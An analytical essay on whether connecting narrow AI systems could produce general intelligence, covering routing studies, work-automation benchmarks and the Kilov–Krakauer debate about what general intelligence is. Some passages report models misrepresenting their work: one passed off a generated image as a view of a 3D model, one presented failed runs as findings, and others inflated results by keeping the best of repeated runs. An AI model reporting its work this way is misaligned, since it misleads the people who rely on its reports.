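# Would organising strong narrow AI systems produce general intelligence?

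## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been beating people at one task after another for about thirty years. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later programs surpassed the best human players of Go and of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, lists all of these as convincing examples of superhuman performance. Such skill can be limited to one field. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates the program AlphaGo as superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

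Researchers call systems of this sort narrow. They contrast them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that would be competent across a wide and open-ended range of tasks at about human level. One proposal for getting there is that the parts already exist, and that general intelligence will follow once somebody connects enough of them properly. Written out, the argument runs:

1. AI systems already exceed humans at many tasks.
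2. General intelligence is competence over enough tasks.
3. What a set of such systems lacks is organisation: something that splits up tasks, chooses which system does each part, remembers results, plans and checks.
4. Engineers can build organisation.

Therefore engineers can get general intelligence by adding organisation to the systems they have.

"Many tasks" in premise 1 may be far fewer than "enough tasks" in premise 2, and only premise 3 closes the gap. If organisation is all that is missing, the systems must already have the necessary skills, or at least their ingredients. Suppose there are *n* systems, and let S₁, …, Sₙ be the sets of tasks that each does well. An organiser that merely picks the right system for each task can do only the tasks in the union of these sets. An organiser that feeds one system's output into another may also do tasks that are in none of the sets. Premise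 3 therefore holds if the union is wide enough, or if the systems' skills can be combined to produce the missing ones. A collection of chess, Go and protein programs meets neither condition, however well it is organised.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses an economic model to show what pooling skills could achieve. In the model, a worker's competence is the harmonic mean of their coding and writing scores, so a low score in either skill keeps competence low. A coder with 9 in coding and 1 in writing gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and a writer with the opposite scores also gets 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5, nearly three times that of any member. This gain depends on the assumption that a firm has the average of its members' skills, and experiments would have to test whether AI systems pool their skills this way.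 The model also separates *competence*, which raises output per worker at any size of firm, from *coordination*, which governs how output changes as the firm grows. Premise 1 is about competence, and premise 3 is mostly about coordination.

### What the words mean

A **narrow system**, such as AlphaGo, is an AI system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also defines narrow AI as lacking transfer, meaning that what the system learns on one task does not make it better at another. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) says that if the context changes even a little, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works again.

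In borderline cases, whether a system counts as narrow or general depends on which tasks one considers and how well it must perform them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classes Apple's voice assistant Siri as narrow, although it handles many kinds of request, because the set of requests is clearly scoped. The paper classes the language models behind the chatbots of 2023 as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple coding, but as general AI of the lowest grade, "Emerging", over the whole range of tasks.

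A language model paired with a narrow chess program plays superhuman chess and is otherwise about as general as the language model alone, so it would be odd to call the pair narrow. It would also be a mistake to count the pair as a success for organising narrow systems, since nearly all of its breadth came from the language model, which was already broad. The same caution applies to most AI teams that people now build.

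**General intelligence** is competence across a wide and open-ended range of tasks, and an ordinary adult is the standard example. Part of the dispute is whether this means having the skills or being able to learn them. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills in their definition of a general system. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which they quote in their survey of definitions, is instead based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work and does not include learning. Morris and colleagues also discuss an edge case, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. They class it as general but not as AI, because the generality belongs to the people.

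**Organisation** is whatever connects separate skills into one working system. The separate programs on a smartphone lack it. Coyne (2018), in *disintegrated intelligence*, observed that a phone can hold face recognition, a program that identifies songs and a translator, and that a smart system ought to do more than combine clever programs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of organised agents producing a financial report. Agent A assigns agent B to find news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and A writes the summary. A harder case is organisation inside a single model. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that models trained to reason at length produce internal debates among distinct perspectives, which question and check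 one another. If they are right, training can produce some organisation that no engineer designed.

The names of the components are less contentious.

| Term | Meaning | Plain example | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | A component that handles one kind of problem and that other components can call on | A chess program that receives a position and returns a move | A part of one neural network that does arithmetic but that nothing outside the network can call separately |
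| Agent | An AI model that acts over many steps, usually with tools, to reach a goal | A model that edits a program, runs the tests and edits again until they pass | A chatbot that makes one web search before it answers |
| Orchestrator | The component that divides a task and assigns the parts to modules or agents | Agent A in the financial report | A router, which sends each whole question to one model and never divides it |
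| Harness | The software around a model that decides what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use | The program that gives a coding model its files, stores its notes and runs its commands | A written instruction to keep notes, which does a similar job without any software |

### Three readings of the conclusion

"Organisation would be enough" can mean that, in principle, some arrangement of existing systems would amount to general intelligence, whether or not anybody ever finds it. It can also be an engineering claim that people can find and build that arrangement, or a forecast that they will do so soon. People easily shift from one of these claims to another, and the in-principle claim is by far the easiest to defend. Similarly, some sequence of keystrokes types out a proof of any provable theorem, but knowing that the sequence exists doesn't help a mathematician find the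 proof.

Routers make the difference measurable, because they are about the simplest orchestrators. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, gave eight small language models 300 questions from HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short passage from four options. The best single model got 65.7 percent right. At least one of the eight was right on 93.7 percent of the questions, so a perfect router would beat the best model by 28 points, and an arrangement far better than any of its members therefore exists. The best real router, which had to choose a model before seeing any answers, gained 2.6 points. Across a family of eleven selection rules fixed in advance, the data were consistent with no gain.

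The perfect chooser does so well because it sees which answers are correct. A router sees only the question. Write G(perfect) for the perfect chooser's gain over the best single model, and G(question) for the most that any rule could gain from the question alone. Shihab and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ G(question) ≤ G(perfect),

and G(question) can lie anywhere in that range. A large G(perfect) is thus no evidence that a workable rule exists. Nor does the failure of the routers they tried prove that no better rule is possible, so the result leaves the engineering claim open. As for the forecast, nothing in these numbers carries a date.

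Even the in-principle gap can overstate what a collection of models can do. If eight systems guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), though each would score 25 percent alone. The HellaSwag models were not guessing, but the calculation shows that "at least one was right" can be weak evidence of combined ability. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested for this kind of luck with five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Chance accounted for 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113.

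Models from different makers specialise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared twenty small models and found that some led in mathematics and others in code. But the routers they tested often failed to choose the right model when few could answer. On questions that at most three of the twenty models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for 21 routing methods, far below what a perfect router would achieve. It proposes letting the router see part of a model's attempt before choosing. That may well help, so the present ceiling may not be permanent.

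### Who holds which premise

Few writers state the whole argument. The closest to a full statement is a short blog post by the commentator Daniel Miessler, *We have Enough AI for AGI* (2025). Miessler wrote that 2024-level AI was already smart enough and needed only orchestration, and predicted success by late 2025 or 2026, and no later than 2028. The prediction is for what Miessler calls functional AGI, an emulation good enough to replace a human knowledge worker, as opposed to technical AGI, which can generalise its knowledge and learning. Because the claim is about 2024-level models, a much stronger 2026 model doing an office worker's job well would not confirm it.

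The philosopher Daniel Kilov defends premise 2 in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026). He argues that a vast collection of expert modules "connected only by tenuous bridges" would be general intelligence, because human expertise is itself largely narrow and brittle. Someone who accepts this view has little need for premise 3, since the collection would already be general intelligence before anyone organised it well.

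Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, also treat general intelligence as a matter of abilities. According to Erika Johnson's account of the essay, written for their university, they look for breadth across domains and depth within them, and conclude that current language models already have enough of both. On that view, AGI has arrived in single models, and premises 3 and 4 are irrelevant. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes general intelligence as a system of AI services that can include the service of developing new services. His account therefore includes gaining skills, while premise 2 requires only having them.

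Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most careful defence of Premise 3. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. They ask only that people take the hypothesis seriously, mainly so that safety work covers it, and they say the timing depends on how cheaply businesses can adopt agents. They would still count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow jobs.

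Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, holds both premises 3 and 4. Chang argues that the main bottleneck is the lack of a layer that ties a model's stored patterns to the task, verifies its reasoning, preserves its commitments and governs when it should assert, revise or refuse. Chang proposes building that layer. Imas and colleagues come close to premise 3 when they write that current models match or exceed people in many domains but are still fairly poor at coordinating. However, they are explaining why the economy has changed so little, and they do not propose a way to build AGI. Evans and colleagues expect more powerful AI to come from "composing richer social systems" of humans and machines rather than from one colossal model.

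Chang, Miessler, and Evans and colleagues all start from capable language models. Mohammed Gharbawi, who writes on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues more tentatively for the version with truly narrow parts. In *The gathering swarm*, he suggests that agents "each specialised in narrow tasks" might together give rise to general intelligence, as ants produce a colony's engineering, but concedes that existing distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes organisation as a route by which many agents that are already general might become a superintelligence. Those more confident in organisation thus tend to assume parts that are already fairly general, so their confidence is weak support for the claim about narrow ones.

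### The objections

Critics of premise 1 say that success on a fixed test may not carry over to the wider task the test represents. Premise 2 faces an objection from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, the scientists Kilov is answering, who hold that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" are not intelligent, because intelligence means solving many problems with a few reusable ideas. A related objection is that neither a high average over many tests nor a correlation among the scores shows that a system has a general ability.

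One objection to premise 3 is that an organiser able to assign any task must understand any task, and so must already be general. Sceptics also suspect that memory and tools help most on the problems their designers had in mind, and much less on unfamiliar ones. Teamwork can also hurt performance; *CooperBench* (2026) reports that cooperating agents perform much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The objection to premise 4 is that if people must redesign the organisation for every new kind of task, they are the ones supplying the general intelligence.

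## What it shows when a system beats humans at a task

Deep Blue won at chess by brute search. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, and it could do nothing except play chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced twenty years later, used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go. Given only the rules, it reached superhuman strength at each game by playing tens of millions of games against itself. The method was general only across board games with fixed rules and a clear result, and DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game. Each network was as narrow as Deep Blue, and the one trained on chess could not play Go.

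The argument's first premise is therefore true, and some version of it has been true since the 1990s, but that does not settle how much follows from it.

### The first-step fallacy

People often describe success at one task as a first step towards general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives examples of commentators writing this way about Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. Dreyfus thought the mistake was to assume a continuum with real AI at the far end, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress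 towards landing on the moon.

Mitchell argues that narrow intelligence does not lie on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, gives an example of how people come to overestimate narrow systems. When a program extracts information from texts, people naturally say that it is "reading", and then credit it with much else that reading involves in a person.

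Dreyfus's criticism was that a narrow success alone can't show progress towards general intelligence, though it might still turn out to lead there. The monkey does get higher as it climbs, so someone who measured only height would record steady progress until it reached the top of the tree. Transfer is a better measure, and Deep Blue does badly on it, because an improved formula for scoring chess positions is no use for translating a letter.

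The argument for organising narrow systems doesn't quite commit this fallacy. Its defenders need only claim that programs such as chess engines are usable parts, not that each has a little general intelligence. No part of a moon rocket could reach the moon by itself either. The monkey analogy doesn't show whether a collection of narrow programs is more like a rocket or like many climbed trees. That depends on which abilities the programs have between them, and the usual list of tasks at which AI has beaten humans is a poor guide to those abilities.

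### Moravec's paradox

The list is a poor guide because people fill it with tasks they find hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and moving evolved over about a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how hard these tasks are.

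If difficulty for people is a bad guide to difficulty for machines, then beating a chess champion is little evidence that a system can do the many tasks that nobody thought to list because any child can do them. Mitchell gives the example of DeepMind describing Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for AI, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

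The paradox describes a period of AI research, and machines have since learned to do some of the things that people find easy. Mitchell, following the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, listed conversation among the things that people do without much thought and that are hardest for machines, but language models now converse routinely.

### Few-shot learning, and what came after it

GPT-3 is the weakest of Mitchell's examples. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but when a user typed a few examples of a new task, such as English words with their French translations, it could often continue correctly without retraining. Researchers call this few-shot learning. It was unreliable, and Mitchell was right that getting machines to use what they have learned in new situations was still an open problem. But Deep Blue had no such ability, and few-shot learning was a real step toward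 general intelligence if such transfer is what counts as progress.

Events since 2021 favour that reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that fills in forms, updates customer records, does research online, analyses scientific data, and builds and tests a website. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), one model helped the company's engineers with software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls that model "almost" AGI, where AGI means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick says this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

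"First step" toward general intelligence was a fair description of GPT-3 but a bad one of Deep Blue, though Deep Blue performed its task far more impressively. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* uses the scheme of Morris and colleagues to separate two scales that people tend to merge: generality, which is how many tasks a system can do, and capability, which is how well it does each. Deep Blue was strong but narrow, while GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was perhaps general but weak. Superhuman results measure only capability, and today's models developed from the weak general systems.

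### From a task to a job

Even for a broad model, a high score on a task can overstate its ability at the work the task comes from, and misleading names are part of the problem. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a piece of a program "UNDERSTAND" because its author hoped it would understand. Mitchell applies the complaint to tests. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on tests named after question answering, reading comprehension and language understanding, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only limited versions of those abilities, and programs could succeed on many of them by using statistical patterns in the questions.

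A test of professional work can mislead in a similar way. Someone with a job has to choose which problem to work on, find out what a vague request means, and judge whether the result is good enough. In a test, the designers have usually done the first two, and a grader does the third. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three tests of paid digital work and found that in all of them the model gets one fixed prompt and returns one set of outputs, without asking the client any questions. They expect systems that score high on such tests to change jobs more than eliminate them, with workers spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

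The choice of tasks also matters. Two of the three tests compare an AI's work with a professional's. In February 2026 the best model matched or beat the professional 74 percent of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's set of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of multimedia projects, the best model did so 4 percent of the time.

Scores can also depend on whether a test is public. The company Mercor extended GDPval with new tasks, and every model it lists did worse on them. Claude Fable 5 fell from 78.6 to 65.3 percent and Grok 4.6 from 86.0 to 61.8 percent. The new tasks may be harder, but that doesn't easily explain why the ranking changed. Fable 5 scored below Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the public tasks but above all four on the new ones. Some of the public scores probably reflected preparation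 for the test.

Vague requests remain a problem for the strongest models. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

### The gap on real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of the direct measurements. It uses 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including 3D product models, architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The professionals spent a mean of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept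 the agent's version as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

The score has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent that fails on more than half of the projects can't replace the freelancers, and even a score of 100 percent wouldn't mean that it could, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people. But the gains within about a year showed that the original 2.5 percent wasn't proof of a deep barrier.

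Some of the rise came from organisation. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round of tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than thirty professional applications and added a second agent, a critic, which reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center found that the critic improved results, since agents tend to overrate their own work.

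The model seems to have mattered more, however. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 percent after an earlier upgrade of the software and time limits. With the critic and the longer limit, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3, and Fable 5 scored 15.8. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Fable 5 costs more per word and had a budget of $150 a project, while the others had $50. Running an old model in the new arrangement would better separate the effect of the model from that of the arrangement.

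Judging the results was also hard for AI. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. On the newer GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9 percent of projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture and submitted it as if it were a view of the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this.

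Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100 percent meaning that it could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent in October. They warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a human had submitted it.

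One of their examples shows how much a missing requirement can matter. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An employee who made that mistake would have produced a worthless study, even if they had done the coding perfectly.

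In November Epoch repeated the test with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so the index does not reflect a large difference in usefulness. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The test is also biased towards failure because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. For example, Epoch removed basic chart-making from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

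### Research from start to finish

Research depends more than most jobs do on choosing problems and judging results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen; the technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent once Epoch allowed for this. Fable 5's method did not help.

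Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The models had rerun nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. This inflates a score even when the method is useless. If the results vary normally around an average, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. The transcripts show that both models recognised this.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still did not match its result. The difficulty therefore lay in carrying out the idea as well as in having it.

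In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers behind those projects rejected both of the resulting papers.

Some evidence points the other way. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that thinks of ideas, runs experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. This is a real end-to-end result, but the workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions, so passing shows competence more than distinction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (end of November 2026) says that in AI companies, agents write code and run experiments, and in some projects propose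 and test ideas, but humans still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Time horizons and mathematics

Anyone who read only these tests would underestimate current AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and METR now finds that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

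The measure depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. In the usual method, the evaluator fits a curve in which the log-odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are

*a* − *b* log *t*,

and the time horizon *h* is the length at which success and failure are equally likely, so log *h* = *a*/*b*. This works well if *b* is clearly positive. On the Remote Labor Index it isn't. The Center for AI Safety found that success stays flat or even rises slightly as the human time increases, so that no sensible value of *h* exists. Some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, stay out of reach, while models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This is Moravec's paradox again with different examples. A 27-hour horizon in software is a major achievement, and it doesn't mean that a model can do 27 hours of any other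 kind of work.

The most striking success is in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the counterexample is very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November the Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI. Mathematics is open-ended, so AI's successes are no longer limited to finite games such as chess and Go.

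These results and the failures at Epoch are compatible. A conjecture is already a precise question, and others can check a proof or counterexample. METR's tasks with checkable answers largely share those features. Epoch's harder tasks lack them, as do many ordinary jobs that few people would call difficult. Current systems can far outperform nearly all humans on a precisely posed problem and still fail at a modest assignment where much of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer.

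### Whose successes are these?

Broadly trained models achieved nearly all of the recent successes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are not narrow systems in any ordinary sense, so premise 1 gives weaker support to the argument about organising narrow ones. Evidence favours a hypothesis only so far as it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. If no collection of narrow programs could amount to general intelligence, however well organised, Fable 5.2 would still have solved its black-hole problems and completed its share of freelance projects, because it isn't such a collection. Its record therefore provides very little evidence about whether organising narrow systems would produce general intelligence.

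A defender of the argument can take "AI systems" in the premise to mean narrow ones, such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero. The premise is then true of a fairly short list of tasks, which doesn't include most of what an office worker does in a day. If the term means today's language models instead, the list is long, but the argument is then about completing systems that are already quite general, which is a different and more plausible project than organising narrow ones.

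The defender can answer that a broad model may itself be a large bundle of narrow skills, in which case its success would support the case for collections. Whether this is right depends on what general intelligence is, a question that test scores can't settle.

Todd considers a version of the argument in which current models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the surrounding software. He replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that even if only the software were missing, getting it right would be a large part of the challenge.

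The Remote Labor Index offers a small example of an organised system inheriting a weakness from one of its parts. In one of the early arrangements, Brand and Burnham note, a language model acted as the organiser and called on a separate program, Google's Veo, whenever a project needed video. Veo was a suitable choice of specialist, but it was bad at rendering text, so the finished videos could contain garbled text however good the language model was.

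## Is general intelligence a collection of skills or the ability to gain new ones?

Premise 2 treats general intelligence as competence over enough tasks, so it requires a way of counting tasks. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, show that this is awkward because the same task can be described in several ways. When a company uses a language model to translate posts on a social network, the model's task could be called "social media", "translation" or "next-token predictions", and the model looks more or less general depending on the description. El-Mhamdi et al. lean towards counting the services a system offers to outside users. By that count, a phone with several hundred unconnected apps is highly general, which is not what most people mean by "general".

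Under premise 2, even if the count is perfect, it does not matter how a system got its skills or what it would do with a task outside the set. The premise's main critics think these two things are what make a system intelligent.

### More with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence. It uses "emergence" as in the study of complex systems, where a system of many parts has an emergent property if a much shorter description, in a few new variables, predicts its behaviour without tracking the parts. For example, fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water from its pressure and mass, ignoring individual molecules. A neural network has an emergent capability if it does a task well because it has formed such a description internally. Emergent intelligence is the use of such descriptions to solve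 a broad range of problems, often by adapting one slightly to fit a new case.

Krakauer and colleagues use a calculator as an example of capability without intelligence. Its engineers gave it many efficient methods, and it is far better at arithmetic than any person, but it can't recognise similarities between its methods or modify one to do something new. Their example of intelligence is how physicists use the inverse-square law, by which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, to describe gravity, electric charge, sound and light. They describe this as doing "more with less", whereas accumulating separate abilities is doing "more with more".

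An ordinary exam may not distinguish a collection of skills from the ability to gain new ones. A student who has memorised separate formulas for gravity, charge, sound and light can get the same marks as one who knows the inverse-square law and where it applies. But only the second student is likely to work out how thinly a spray can covers a wall from twice as far away.

Researchers can also look inside the system, although the answer isn't always clear. A network called OthelloGPT, trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, was found to have formed an internal representation of the board. That looks like compression, but Krakauer and colleagues report that another study concluded the representation was a large "bag of heuristics", which is closer to a collection of tricks.

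Krakauer and colleagues judged in 2025 that language models show emergent capability at best. They based this partly on an experiment in which monkeys and people learned to associate arbitrary symbols. Both could learn the hidden structure of the task by trial and error, and similar patterns of activity then appeared in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People could also reach that state within minutes when somebody explained the task. Nobody, they wrote, had yet demonstrated this in a language model. Models regularly take up unfamiliar tasks from written instructions, so the missing evidence concerns what the instructions change inside them. "Diverse calculators" also now seems a poor description of systems that helped find the Jacobian counterexample, though that success doesn't show that the model reasoned by analogy.

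### Kilov's consistency argument

Kilov accepts the distinction but thinks that most human intelligence falls on the wrong side of it. His argument has four premises:

1. Human expertise consists mostly of patterns stored for one narrow field, and it often fails when the field changes slightly.
2. People rightly call this expertise intelligence.
3. Consistency requires them to say the same of a machine with the same structure.
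4. A collection of millions of expert modules would have that structure, and would cover far more fields than any person.

Therefore such a collection would be general intelligence.

The evidence for the first premise begins with research on analogy. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some of the students had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one experiment, 76 percent of the students who had read the story and been told it might help found at least a partial version of the answer, compared with 8 percent of those who hadn't read it.

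In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall. Of the 15 who weren't told that a story might help, 3 solved the tumour problem, and Gick and Holyoak thought perhaps only one of the three had used the analogy. A second group's instructions included one extra sentence saying that one of the stories would give a hint, and 11 of the 12 students solved it. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well.

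Kilov reads these results as showing that analogical reasoning is rare and difficult, but the students' difficulty was specifically in noticing that something in their memory was relevant. Nearly all of them could use the analogy once they knew to look for one, even though the hint didn't say which story to use. In terms of the argument about organising narrow systems, they lacked organisation rather than skill.

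Most of Kilov's other evidence concerns experts. By his account, the researchers in each of the following studies changed something about the experts' usual task.

| Experts | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess players | The pieces stood in random positions instead of positions from real games | The experts' advantage in remembering the board largely disappeared |
| Surgeons | They used a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery | Years of practice and number of operations did not predict their scores; earlier use of that simulator did |
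| Bridge players | The experimenters changed the rules arbitrarily | The more expert the player, the harder it was to adapt |
| Accountants | A new tax law replaced an old one | Experts had more trouble applying it than novices |
| Radiologists | They searched for the cartoon character Waldo instead of reading scans | They did no better than other people |

Kilov adds the case of Garry Kasparov, who beat one opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 with him a month later, when both had computers to help. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. A single match is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a narrow program could supply much of what made him the better player.

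Great scientists are a harder case for Kilov, since some seem to find one unifying idea after another. He concedes that the inverse-square law is a real example of emergent intelligence, but suggests that many runs of success may be luck. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, he writes, about ten will get at least fifteen heads. The correct figure is about 207, since the chance is 21,700 in 2²⁰, or 2.1 percent, so luck could explain such runs even more easily than he thought. Still, showing that luck could produce such runs doesn't show that it produced Newton's.

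The studies make a good case that experts' skills are narrower than they look. The argument is weak where it moves from "intelligence" to "general intelligence". People call Kasparov's chess intelligent, but not general. When they say a person has general intelligence, they usually mean that the person could have learned a different profession, such as surgery or accounting, and can still learn new skills, such as bridge.

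### Is learning brittle too?

All the studies in the table measure how well a skill someone has already learned transfers to other tasks. They don't measure how much practice the same person would need to gain the next skill, and someone whose skills transfer poorly could still learn new ones quickly. For example, the surgeons' years in the operating theatre didn't help them with the simulator, but earlier use of the simulator did, as one would expect if people learn the device by using it.

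Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence partly as a general capacity for learning and solving problems quickly. Kilov's evidence counts against their claim that people typically solve problems by analogy, but it has little bearing on their claim about learning. He describes the experiment in which people grasped a task within minutes of hearing an explanation, but never explains how a collection of fixed modules could do the same.

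He could reply that human learning isn't so impressive either. Becoming an expert takes years, and Kilov says that when people do carry an abstract idea into a new field, they typically do it by accumulating knowledge of that field. But narrow programs practise far more than human experts do. AlphaZero played more than ten million games of each board game it learned, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 2,700 years to play ten million. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero, since a child learning chess already knows about objects, opponents and taking turns.

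Another possible reply is to add a module that builds new modules, much as Drexler's AI services can. This would answer the objection, but only by abandoning premise 2 in its current form, because the collection's generality would then come from the one part that can learn.

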